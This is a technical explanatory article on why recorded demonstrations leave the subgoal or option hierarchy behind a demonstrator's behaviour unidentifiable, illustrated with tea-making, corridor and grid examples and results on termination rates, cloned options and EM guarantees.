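# Why demonstrations do not fix a single hierarchy of subgoals

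## What does it mean to explain behaviour by subgoals, and when is such an explanation identifiable?

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator, such as a person guiding a robot arm, a driver, or another program. Some methods copy the demonstrator's choices moment by moment. Others look for a structure behind the choices, such as a sequence of subgoals, a set of skills that start and stop, or a tree of tasks and subtasks. This structure can be useful because a skill learned in one task may be reusable in another. It also appears to describe what the demonstrator was trying to do.

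Many subgoal hierarchies can reproduce the same demonstrations equally well, so a good fit gives no reason to believe in one of them over the rest.

### One cup of tea, three descriptions

A camera records a person making tea in six actions: filling the kettle, switching it on, taking a cup from the cupboard, putting in a tea bag, pouring the water, and taking out the bag.

One observer describes making tea as a single task with no parts. A second describes it as a list of six steps, each with its own aim. A third groups the steps into a tree, in which making tea consists of getting hot water (filling the kettle, switching it on), preparing the cup (taking it out, putting in the bag) and brewing (pouring the water, taking out the bag).

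Every observer has accounted for every action, but they disagree about how the person organised them. If the one-task description is right, the tea maker settled on one aim and carried it through. If the list is right, the tea maker took up a new aim six times. If the tree is right, switching on the kettle also completed a larger subgoal, while filling it did not. At most one of these descriptions is correct for this person making this cup of tea, and possibly none is.

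### States, actions and options

We can make such descriptions precise using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and reward. At each time step, the world is in a *state*, which includes whatever matters for the next choice (for example, that the kettle is full but off). The agent takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

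A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that collecting one requires no access to the expert's internal decision-making. This is convenient, but it also means that a demonstration can leave the expert's subgoals ambiguous.

A *subgoal* is a state or condition that, according to some explanation, the demonstrator aims for on the way to the final goal. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of leaving a building, where the subgoals are to go to the elevator, take it down and walk out. In this scheme, a high-level policy picks a subgoal, and a separate low-level policy for that subgoal picks the actions. When a termination rule stops the low-level policy, the high-level policy picks again.

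The standard way to formalise a skill is the *option*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option may start;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Their example is an option for opening a door. It can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. When an option ends, a policy over options selects the next one, and the time step when this happens is called a *boundary*.

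None of an option's three parts specifies an aim. An option can stop at random, or after a fixed number of steps, without having achieved anything. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), reserves the name "subgoal option" for an option with an objective attached. So to explain behaviour by subgoals is to claim that it comes in chunks and that those chunks have objectives.

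Sutton and colleagues deliberately allow options of any size. They treat every action as an option that lasts one step, so the six-step list of the tea maker's actions is as legitimate a set of options as any coarser one. They also allow options that select other options, which gives a *nested hierarchy*, with parts inside larger parts. The *depth* of the hierarchy is its number of levels.

Every hierarchy, however elaborate, determines a single way of choosing plain actions, called the flat policy. The flat policy usually has a memory, because the next action depends on the option in progress as well as on the current state. Demonstrations are samples of the flat policy, and many hierarchies can produce the same one.

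### What the learner does not see

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the program searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions have the highest value. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe the usual loop, which is to estimate a reward, train a policy on it, compare the result with the demonstrations, and repeat until the two are close. The learner cannot observe the reward, and different rewards can account for the same behaviour even without subgoals. If the demonstrator also plans with options, the learner cannot observe those either. The algorithm in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore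 lists every sequence of options consistent with one observed path of actions, along with the probability that each sequence would have produced that path.

Hierarchical imitation learning tries to recover the demonstrator's policies rather than the reward. It usually learns a high-level policy for decisions over long stretches and low-level policies for the actions within them. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) lists several families of methods for learning both. Demonstrations differ in how much of this hierarchy they record. In Le and colleagues' setting, the expert can provide a hierarchical demonstration, which labels each subgoal and the states and actions that belong to it. Removing the subgoals and joining the segments gives an ordinary demonstration. In *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, Zhang and Paschalidis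 (2020) study this harder case, where the learner receives one unsegmented sequence of states and actions, with no record of which option was running at each step or when it stopped. They add that the number of options is usually unknown in practice too.

### Likelihood and observational equivalence

The *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability that it gives to the observed demonstrations. For an explanation built from options, Zhang and Paschalidis set out the calculation step by step. The demonstrator first either stops the current option or continues it. After a stop, the demonstrator picks a new option in the light of the current state. The option's policy then supplies an action, and the world moves on. The probability of a complete history, hidden parts included, is the product over all time steps of four factors:

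P(stop or continue | state, previous option) × P(option | state, previous option, stop or continue) × P(action | state, option) × P(next state | state, action)

The learner observes only the states and actions, so the likelihood is the sum of this product over every hidden history that could have accompanied them. With three options, each step has four possibilities, because the demonstrator can continue the current option or stop and start any one of the three. A demonstration of making tea in six actions therefore has up to 4⁶ = 4,096 possible hidden histories.

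A smaller example shows how two explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose the tea maker sometimes uses a mug and sometimes a glass, but otherwise does everything the same way each time. A *late-choice* explanation has one option, "make tea", whose policy takes a mug or a glass with probability ½ each once the cupboard is open. An *early-choice* explanation has two options, "make tea in a mug" and "make tea in a glass". The person picks one at the start, with probability ½ each, and follows it to the end.

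Under late choice, a recording with a mug has probability 1 × ½ = ½. Under early choice, summing over the two possible options gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A recording with a glass also has probability ½ under both explanations, so any set of *n* independent demonstrations has likelihood (½)ⁿ under either one. Explanations that assign the same probability to every possible demonstration are *observationally equivalent*.

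Some facts about the demonstrator can be known even when two explanations are equivalent. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, define identifiability for one quantity at a time. A quantity is *identifiable* if any two models under consideration that imply the same distribution of observations also give it the same value. In the tea example, the probability of using a mug is identifiable because it is ½ under both explanations. The number of options is not identifiable, because it is one under late choice and two under early choice. The moment at which the person settled on a mug is not identifiable either.

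*Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) makes the same point about a different statistical problem, that many equivalent models may still all give the same value for the one quantity that matters. It is therefore better to ask which features of a hierarchy are identifiable than whether the whole hierarchy is. The answer also depends on which explanations are considered. For example, ruling out early choice in advance leaves only one possible number of options.

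One kind of equivalence is harmless. If we number the tea maker's options 1 and 2, then swap the numbers throughout, every probability, boundary and grouping stays the same. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this label swapping. A model with *r* hidden classes has *r*! such relabellings, so three options can be numbered in 6 ways. They regard identifiability up to renaming as largely enough for practical use, and from here on "identifiable" means identifiable in this sense. Early and late choice still count as different explanations, because renaming cannot turn one option into two or move a decision from the cupboard to the kitchen door.

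### Too few demonstrations, or the wrong kind

A learner might fail to settle on an explanation for two reasons, which the economist Charles Manski calls statistical imprecision and identification problems. Imprecision comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Manski writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that more data will not resolve identification problems, though better data may reduce them. He credits the distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed a thought experiment in which the full probability distribution of the observations is already known and one asks what remains undecided.

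The tea maker can illustrate both. Add a *biased* explanation, identical to late choice except that the probability of taking a mug is 0.7. After 20 demonstrations, 12 of them with a mug, the biased explanation has about 95 per cent of the likelihood of the even-odds one. After 200 demonstrations, 104 of them with a mug, the even-odds explanation is more than a million times as likely to have produced the data. More demonstrations can therefore separate these two explanations, but they cannot separate early choice from late choice, because the ratio of those likelihoods is exactly 1 for any number of demonstrations.

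Manski's simple example of an identification problem is a survey in which some people's answers are missing. A larger survey has more answers but also more gaps. An ordinary demonstration is an extreme case, because the option labels are missing from every record. Each new recording of the tea maker adds six more actions, all without option labels.

Even when data cannot identify a single explanation, they may rule some out. Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* when data and assumptions together narrow it to a set of values smaller than the full range but larger than a single point. In the tea maker example, the 200 demonstrations almost ruled out the biased explanation but left both early and late choice possible. Partial identification is often the realistic goal for hierarchies of subgoals, and reporting all the remaining hierarchies is more honest than reporting only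 the one an algorithm happened to return.

### Predicting behaviour and describing the demonstrator

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either early or late choice will do for getting a robot to make tea in the same kitchen, with the same mix of mugs and glasses. But finding out when the tea maker decided requires the correct explanation.

The philosopher W. V. Quine drew this distinction for grammar in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English by one system, and boys in another school learn it by the other, until they all sound alike. Both systems *fit* the speech of all the boys, meaning that they describe it correctly. Each system *guides* only the boys who learned by it, because a system must be a cause of their speech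 to guide it. In Quine's strict usage, a rule guides only a person who knows it and can state it.

His formal example applies to subgoals almost unchanged. Two equivalent grammars divide a sentence ABC differently, one into AB and C, the other into A and BC. If the letters stand for "take the cup", "put in the bag" and "pour the water", then putting in the bag fits either with the first step, as part of preparing the cup, or with the last, as part of brewing.

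Noam Chomsky and his followers held that one of the equivalent grammars could still be the right one, because speakers follow it without being able to state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he argued that the claim means something only if it connects with how speakers would behave in some observable circumstances beyond accepting the same sentences. He thought that asking speakers which grammar they follow was circular, since the investigator has no test yet for what the question means. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but argues that he did not.

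It seems fair to ask what would make a statement about subgoals true, though this is easier to answer in some cases than in others. If the demonstrator is a program with options written into its code, "it was running option 2 at step 4" has a clear meaning, whether or not anyone can recover the fact from the program's behaviour. The answer is less clear for a person making tea, but the early-choice and late-choice explanations at least differ about what the person had already decided while the kettle was heating.

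Much engineering research does not depend on settling this question. Klissarov and colleagues report that researchers construct options for several purposes, including better task performance, wider exploration, transfer to new tasks and faithful reconstruction of recorded behaviour. They also say that it is still unclear what counts as good structure. A set of options can serve all of those purposes without being the set the demonstrator used, so its usefulness to a learner is only weak evidence that the demonstrator had it in mind.

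## Why can many different subgoal sequences produce the same path?

A demonstrator who takes the shortest way to a goal also takes the shortest way to every place along the route. This follows from the *principle of optimality*, which Bellman (1954) stated in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* for any process made up of successive decisions. The principle is that, whatever the first decisions were, the rest must be optimal for the resulting state.

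Suppose a shortest path from S to G passes through X. The part from X to G must also be a shortest path, because otherwise we could shorten the whole path by replacing that part with a shorter one. The same argument applies to the part from S to X. A demonstrator who heads for X and then for G can therefore take the same path as one who heads straight for G. We can add any other state on the path as a subgoal too, as long as the subgoals are in the order the path reaches them.

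Bellman valued the principle of optimality because it makes planning easier. A planner needs only a rule for the best decision in the current state. This makes the plan harder for an observer to infer, because the best next move can be the same whether the demonstrator has planned the whole route or only the first part.

### A corridor of five cells

A demonstrator in a corridor of five cells starts in cell 1, wants to reach cell 5 and always takes a shortest path, so the recording is 1-2-3-4-5. Each of the three interior cells may or may not have been a subgoal, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of subgoals, from none to all three.

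Each of these sets leads to the recorded path with certainty, so each has likelihood 1, however many times we repeat the recording. The number of sets doubles with each extra interior cell, so a corridor of 22 cells has more than a million.

The recording rules out some explanations. A demonstrator who aimed for cell 4, then cell 2, then cell 5 would have turned back, so that sequence has likelihood 0. But the recording does not show which cells, if any, the demonstrator was aiming for while passing through them in order.

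Walls make such ties more common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, by Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), includes a larger grid with walls, where any subgoal in three of the corridors explains the demonstrations equally well. In a figure from *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025), adding an obstacle creates a tie. Without the obstacle, the best routes to three candidate subgoals differ from the demonstrated path. When the obstacle blocks the direct way to two of them, the demonstrated path becomes the best route to the subgoals.

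### Do mistakes give the subgoals away?

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes might reveal their subgoals. A common model of an imperfect demonstrator is the *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). The value is what the demonstrator can expect to gain after taking the action, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

Suppose that every step costs *c*, that the demonstrator cares equally about costs now and later, and that the current target is *d* cells ahead. Going forward reaches the target at a total cost of *cd*. Stepping back first costs *c*(*d* + 2), because the demonstrator must also undo the step. The difference is 2*c*, whatever the target, and so

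P(forward) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βc))

With β and *c* both equal to 1, this is about 0.88. Cell 1 is a dead end with only one way out, so a run without mistakes involves three choices and has likelihood 0.88³, or about 0.68, under all eight sets of subgoals. Any given run with mistakes is also equally likely under all eight, because the demonstrator moves on to the next target on reaching the current one, so the target is always ahead and a step back always wastes two steps.

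The tie breaks if the demonstrator *discounts*, which means valuing a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose reaching the current target is worth 10 and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9. In cell 2, a demonstrator aiming for cell 3 compares 9 for going forward with 7.29 for going back. A demonstrator aiming for cell 5 compares 7.29 with 5.90. The gap is smaller for the distant target, so with β = 1 the chance of stepping back is about 20 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the near one. This difference is weak evidence, so if cell 3 is the subgoal, it takes about 400 choices in cell 2, on average, before that explanation is 20 times as likely as the one with no subgoal.

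This evidence also depends heavily on the assumed model of mistakes. Šošić and colleagues regard the preference for nearby subgoals as an artefact, partly because a recording may have ended before the demonstrator reached the goal. They rescale the values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In the corridor, forward then scores 1 and back scores 0 for every target ahead, so those targets are exactly tied again. The same recordings can therefore provide a little information about the subgoals or none, depending on a modelling choice that the recordings may not determine.

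### A grid with several shortest paths

The corridor has only one shortest path, but a 3 by 3 grid has several, and subgoals affect which of them the demonstrator is likely to take. The grid's cells are A, B, C in the top row, D, E, F in the middle row and G, H, I in the bottom row. The demonstrator moves from A to I one cell at a time, never diagonally. Every shortest path has two moves right and two moves down. There are six such paths, and four of them pass through the centre cell, E.

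We also assume that the demonstrator picks uniformly at random among the shortest paths to each successive subgoal. This matches the model proposed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), in which paths with equal reward are equally likely.

Now suppose that we record the path A-B-E-F-I. Its likelihood depends on the subgoals as follows.

| Subgoals before I | Shortest paths on each leg | Likelihood |
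|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1/6 |
| E | 2 × 2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 × 3 | 1/3 |
| B and E | 1 × 1 × 2 | 1/2 |
| B, E and F | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |

Making every cell on the path a subgoal gives the best fit. This is true of any recorded path, including one from a demonstrator who had no subgoals and happened to go that way.

### Why likelihood favours more subgoals

The table reflects a general rule that adding a subgoal X on a shortest path from A to I can raise the likelihood or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The likelihood is 1 divided by the number of paths the demonstrator might have taken, and adding X cannot increase that number. Joining a shortest path from A to X with a shortest path from X to I always makes a shortest path from A to I, and different pairs make different paths, so the number of paths through X cannot exceed the total number of shortest paths from A to I.

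Adding a subgoal X leaves the path unchanged when every shortest path to the goal already goes through X, as in the corridor. Similarly, if every shortest path between two rooms uses the same doorway, walking through it is no evidence that the demonstrator was aiming for it, even though doorways seem like natural subgoals.

Giving each state its own subgoal produces a *degenerate decomposition*, which fits the demonstrations perfectly but is uninformative. Šošić and colleagues note that such a decomposition can reproduce any optimal rule for choosing actions. Methods therefore need something other than fit to limit the number of subgoals, and they differ in what they use.

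Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning with Vector Quantized Models*, train a program to divide recordings into segments that each end at a subgoal. Each division is scored by the log probability of the recorded actions, minus a penalty α for each segment. For A-B-E-F-I, using the likelihoods in the table, every cell becomes a subgoal if α is below about 0.55, and there are no subgoals before I if α is above about 0.69. In between, the best choice is a single subgoal before I, either B or F. The number of subgoals found in this recording thus depends largely on the penalty.

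A prior, the probability given to each explanation before seeing the data, can serve the same purpose. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) sorts the recorded actions into groups that each share a subgoal. Its prior, a Chinese restaurant process, lets each action join an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or start a new group with probability proportional to a setting η. For four actions and η = 1, a single group has prior probability 1/4, while four separate groups have 1/24. Ignoring the prior on where the subgoals lie, this sixfold preference exactly offsets the sixfold gain in likelihood from making every cell on the grid path a subgoal. A smaller η would favour one group, and a larger η would favour four.

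The problem persists in recent robotics. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use one to three demonstrations to infer short computer programs that specify a task's goals, subgoals and constraints. They report that many programs can describe the same demonstration, so the search is degenerate without a prior. They also score each program on whether it is specific enough to make the demonstration more likely than plausible alternatives.

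### How repetition can favour the right subgoal

Although likelihood alone is a poor guide to the number of subgoals, repeated demonstrations can provide evidence for a particular subgoal. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the grid eight times and uses each of the four routes through E twice. E is the only cell between the start and the goal that is on all eight paths, so it is the only single subgoal that fits them all.

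Each crossing has probability 1/4 if E is the subgoal and 1/6 if there is no subgoal, a ratio of 1.5. Over eight crossings the ratio is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. A demonstrator with no subgoal would pass through the centre on all eight crossings only (2/3)⁸ of the time, or about 4 per cent, which would be quite a coincidence. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) uses the same coincidence reasoning in its model of how people infer subgoals.

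The variety of routes matters. If all eight crossings had followed A-B-E-F-I, B would fit better than E, with a likelihood of 1/3 per crossing compared with 1/4 for E.

The number of crossings needed to favour a subgoal at the centre depends on the prior. If "no subgoal" and "one subgoal" start with even odds, and the probability of "one subgoal" is divided equally among the seven cells between the start and the goal, the centre starts with probability 1/14, against 1/2 for no subgoal. The data must therefore favour the centre by more than 7 to 1. Four crossings give 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1, which is too little, and five give 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which is just enough. After eight crossings, the odds are about 3.7 to 1 in favour of the centre. An observer who initially thought "no subgoal" ten times as probable as "one subgoal" would need eleven crossings to favour the centre.

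*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) applies this logic to task rules written as logical formulas. A restrictive formula with a low prior can become more probable than a simpler one after enough demonstrations satisfy it. The idea comes from psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's *size principle*, that a hypothesis allowing fewer outcomes assigns more probability to each.

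The count also depends on the rule for choosing among equal paths. Suppose the demonstrator instead chooses evenly between the good moves in each cell. With no subgoal, a path through the centre has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, because the demonstrator faces a choice in three cells. With E as the subgoal, the probability is still 1/4. The ratio is now 2 per crossing, so three crossings overcome the 7 to 1 prior. Ziebart and colleagues compared path-by-path and action-by-action models on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On routes held back from training, the path-by-path model assigned almost three times the probability that the action-by-action model did, on geometric average. This supports the path-by-path assumption for taxi drivers, though it may not hold for other demonstrators.

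### Exact ties and near ties

In the grid, a subgoal at the centre and no subgoal are *almost tied* as explanations of the path, and repeated demonstrations and a prior can settle which to prefer. The tie in the corridor is *exact*, like the one between early and late choice in the tea example, so only a different kind of data can break it.

A demonstrator on the grid who has no subgoal but avoids the corner cells C and G takes the same four routes through the centre, each with probability 1/4, as one whose subgoal is E. The two explanations tie exactly, so no number of crossings from A to I can distinguish aiming for the centre from avoiding the corners. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for explanations of the second type by choosing the prohibitions that make the demonstrations most likely.

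A single crossing from a different starting point could distinguish between these explanations. The shortest way from C to I is C-F-I, and a demonstrator who only avoids corners will take it. One who must visit E first will need four moves instead of two. Similarly, in the corridor, a demonstrator who starts in cell 4 will turn back only if an earlier cell is a subgoal.

Chance can create similar situations if moves do not always have their intended result. A demonstrator who slips past a subgoal may have to go back for it, while one with no subgoal can carry on. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) measures how much such commitment slows an agent in a small grid with random moves. The best agent that must finish each subtask before choosing another needs 12 steps on average, and the best agent that can reconsider at every step needs 8.

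## Why do the data leave open where one skill ends and the next begins?

In the corridor and the grid, each subgoal ended when the demonstrator reached it. An option can end wherever its termination condition allows, so an observer also has to work out where each option ended. This is often impossible because a demonstrator who ends an option and immediately chooses it again behaves exactly like one who continues it.

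### Ending an option and choosing it again

Two parts of the options model need symbols. In each state *s*:

- bᵢ(s) is the probability that option *i* ends when the demonstrator arrives in *s* with that option in progress;
- hⱼ(s) is the probability that the high-level policy picks option *j* after an ending.

Each option also has its own policy for choosing actions, and the recording shows only those actions and the states.

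Suppose option *i* was in progress at the previous step. To switch to a different option *j*, the demonstrator must end *i* and then pick *j*, so

P(switch from i to j) = bᵢ(s) hⱼ(s)

The demonstrator can stay with *i* in two ways, by not ending it or by ending it and picking it again:

P(stay with i) = 1 − bᵢ(s) + bᵢ(s) hᵢ(s)

*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) uses the same formula to combine termination and choice into one rule for the next option. The demonstrator's actions depend on which option is in progress, not on whether it has just restarted. The likelihood of a recording therefore depends on *b* and *h* only through the probabilities of switching to another option or staying with the current one.

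With two options, h₂ = 1 − h₁, which leaves three unknowns in each state: b₁, b₂ and h₁. There are only two equations:

b₁(1 − h₁) = rate of switching from 1 to 2

b₂h₁ = rate of switching from 2 to 1

Suppose these rates are 0.2 and 0.3. One solution is h₁ = 0.5, b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.6. Another is h₁ = 0.4, b₁ = 1/3 and b₂ = 0.75. Every h₁ from 0.3 to 0.8 works. b₂ would exceed 1 if h₁ were below 0.3, and b₁ would exceed 1 if h₁ were above 0.8.

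If the rates are the same in every state, then in the long run option 1 is in progress 60 per cent of the time, and the demonstrator changes option about 24 times in 100 steps, with each change marking a boundary.

| h₁ | b₁ | b₂ | Changes of option per 100 steps | Boundaries per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 1 | 24 | 57 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 24 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 24 | 48 |
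| 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 | 24 | 75 |

Any given recording has the same probability under every row. Yet option 1 lasts 3.5 steps on average in the top row and exactly one step in the bottom row. Even an observer who knew which option was in progress at every step would not know how often the demonstrator had made a new decision.

In general, h₁ can be anywhere from the rate of switching from skill 2 to skill 1 up to 1 minus the rate of switching from skill 1 to skill 2. This range is wider when switching is rarer. If the two rates are 0.03 and 0.02, respectively, h₁ could be anything from 0.03 to 0.98, so a demonstrator who stays with each skill for a long time reveals very little about the high-level policy.

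If every recording begins with a fresh choice of option, and the observer can tell the options apart, the share of recordings that begin with option 1 gives h₁ in the starting states, but not in other states.

### Why a third option helps

With three options there are five unknowns in each state (three values of *b* and two free values of *h*) and six switching rates. Dividing one rate by another cancels the termination probability:

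(rate from 1 to 2) / (rate from 1 to 3) = b₁h₂ / b₁h₃ = h₂ / h₃

Suppose that option 1 switches to 2 at a rate of 0.12 and to 3 at a rate of 0.08, so h₂ is 1.5 times h₃. If option 2 switches to 1 at 0.25 and to 3 at 0.10, then h₁ is 2.5 times h₃. Since h₁, h₂ and h₃ must add up to 1, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each switching rate by the h of the new option gives the termination probabilities, b₁ = 0.12/0.3 = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If option 3 switches to 1 at a rate of 0.40, b₃ is 0.8. The rate from 3 to 2 must then be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the model can be checked against the observed rate.

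This works in any state where each of the three options is sometimes in progress on arrival, sometimes ends there and is sometimes chosen there. More options give more checks, because *K* options have 2*K* − 1 unknowns and *K*(*K* − 1) rates.

The argument also holds only if the high-level policy ignores which option has just ended. A tea maker who has just finished preparing the cup may be less likely to choose that skill again. If *h* can depend on the previous option, the ratios no longer help, and b₁ in this example could be anything from 0.2 (if the skill never restarts) to 1 (if it ends at every step). In many learning programs, the question does not arise. Chen and colleagues, for instance, train a single network to choose the next option from the current state and the previous option, with no separate termination rule. In such a program, a boundary can only be a visible change of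 option.

Even when *b* and *h* are identifiable, the individual boundaries may not be. In the three-option example, the demonstrator stays with option 1 with probability 0.8, which is the sum of 0.6 for continuing it and 0.2 for ending and restarting it. One in four of the steps that seem to continue option 1 is therefore a boundary, and the recording does not show which ones.

### Cloned options and two degenerate decompositions

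So far we have assumed that the switching rates are known. In practice, the learner has to infer the options from the actions, which is possible only if the options produce different actions.

Suppose we replace option 2 with two copies, 2a and 2b, that have the same policy and termination probabilities, and let the high-level policy divide h₂ between them in any proportion. The probabilities of the recordings stay the same, because the actions don't depend on which copy is in progress. We can call such copies *cloned options*. Allman and colleagues describe the same problem in simpler models, where the probabilities of two identical hidden classes can vary freely as long as their sum stays fixed.

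Clones make the number of options unidentifiable and also invalidate the ratio argument. An explanation with options 1, 2a and 2b nominally has three options, but the rate of switching between the clones 2a and 2b does not affect behaviour, so h₁ can still be anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

Two options can also have the same policy in some states and different policies in others. In the early-choice explanation of the tea maker's behavior, "make tea in a mug" and "make tea in a glass" have the same policy until the cupboard is open, so a recording that stops while the kettle is heating cannot show which option is in progress.

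Suppose a demonstrator goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, independently at each step. One explanation is a single option that never ends and goes left 70 per cent of the time. Another is a pair of options, "left" and "right", which both end after every step, and a high-level policy that picks "left" 70 per cent of the time. These are the two degenerate decompositions, with one skill for the whole demonstration or one skill per action. Both fit the data equally well, but a 100-step recording has no internal boundaries under the first and 99 under the second. Training can also produce such solutions, and Chen and colleagues warn that a learned hierarchy may collapse into one policy for the whole task.

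Both explanations fit any demonstrator whose choices depend only on the current state. If the choices also depend on earlier events, a single option without memory no longer fits. An observer can therefore learn about options from correlations between actions at different times that the current state doesn't explain.

### What hidden Markov models show

The oldest theorems about recovering hidden states this way concern *hidden Markov models*, in which a hidden state changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and each observation depends only on the current hidden state. Allman and colleagues credit Petrie with proving, decades earlier, that the probabilities in such a model are generically identifiable up to renaming the hidden states. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model with randomly drawn probabilities would almost certainly not be an exception.

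Their own proof takes the hidden state in the middle of a stretch of observations and divides the observations into those before that moment, the one at that moment, and those after it. Given that hidden state, the three groups are independent of each other. A theorem by J. Kruskal shows that three independent views of a hidden variable determine its probabilities if its values look different enough in each view, whereas two views are not enough.

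The stretch can be short. With *r* hidden states and *κ* possible observations, 2*k* + 1 consecutive observations are enough if

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. Three hidden states need five consecutive observations if there are two possible observations, and three if there are three. Ten hidden states need 19 with two possible observations, but only five with four. (The learner still needs enough recordings to estimate how often each such stretch occurs.)

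The theorem's exceptions have measure zero, but they matter for options because real skills are not drawn at random. People and programmers build skills with shared parts and with actions that never occur, and Petrie's conditions exclude observations of probability zero. The theorem also assumes that the number of hidden states is known. If a learner allows for four options when the demonstrator has three, the fourth can always be a copy of one of the others, so the true behaviour falls among the exceptions.

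A more basic difficulty is that options do not form an ordinary hidden Markov model, because both the next state of the world and an option's chance of ending depend on the current state. For example, a door-opening skill ends once the door is open.

### Hidden states that respond to what happens

Economists face a similar problem when they study decisions that depend on something they cannot see, such as a worker's beliefs about a job. Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, allow the hidden state to depend on its own previous value and on the previous observation, which includes an action and an observed state. Four consecutive observations are enough to recover the probabilities if they do not change over time, and five are enough if they do.

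The options model has this form once we pair each action with the state that it leads to. The current option then depends on the previous option and on the state that the last action produced. Hu and Shum's proof for a discrete hidden state, given in their slides, arranges the observed probabilities in matrices and combines four of these matrices into one. Each eigenvalue of the combined matrix corresponds to one hidden state, and its eigenvector gives the probabilities of what happens next from that hidden state. The proof requires the matrices to be invertible and the eigenvalues to all differ, so it does not cover cloned options, which would have equal eigenvalues.

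The conditions are also hard to meet in simple environments. The proof compares cases where the same observation follows two different earlier ones, so the same action must be able to lead to the same next state from two different states. In the five-cell corridor, a step to the right can end in cell 3 only if it began in cell 2. The theorem therefore does not apply there, but this alone does not prove that the options are unidentifiable.

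Even where the theorem applies, estimates may be imprecise with realistic amounts of data. Hu and Shum simulated 50,000 decision-makers with a two-valued hidden state and estimated the model 200 times. For one probability close to 0.05, the standard error was about 0.002 when the hidden states were observed and 0.075 when they were not. For options, the theorem also recovers only the switching rates. With two options, the termination probabilities remain as undetermined as they were in the table.

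### What Zhang and Paschalidis proved

Zhang and Paschalidis asked whether a version of *expectation-maximisation*, or EM, can find the demonstrator's options from one long, unsegmented recording. EM starts from a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps. It first uses the current parameters to calculate how probable each option and each ending was at every time step, given the whole recording. It then picks new parameters that best fit the recording when weighted by those probabilities.

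They proved that if the recording is long enough and the initial guess is close enough to the true parameters, the estimates end up close to those parameters with high probability. They describe this as the first performance guarantee for a hierarchical imitation learning algorithm given only states and actions.

The guarantee applies to a *correctly specified* model, meaning that the expert does use options and the learner knows how many there are and what form their probabilities take. The model also differs slightly from the standard one in that, when an option does not end, there is a small known probability that the next option is drawn at random from all of them. This "failure" mechanism makes the proof easier because it helps the influence of the past fade. It does not remove the tie between two options, because each state still has three unknowns and two equations.

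One assumption in the proof is called "identifiability", but the word has a different meaning in this report. The assumption requires the algorithm's update to have a single best answer for any guess near the truth. This can hold even when other parameters explain the demonstrations equally well, because each update takes the current guess about the hidden options as given.

The proof also requires every update to shrink the distance to the true parameters by at least a fixed factor, and this condition does exclude nearby rivals. Suppose a rival set of parameters close to the true one gives every recording the same probability as the true one does. With unlimited data, an update that starts from the rival returns the rival, since it already fits perfectly, so the distance does not shrink. The condition therefore fails for a model with two options and separate probabilities in each state,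 because that model has a continuous range of rivals arbitrarily close to the true parameters. Zhang and Paschalidis acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice, and they could not verify it in their own example.

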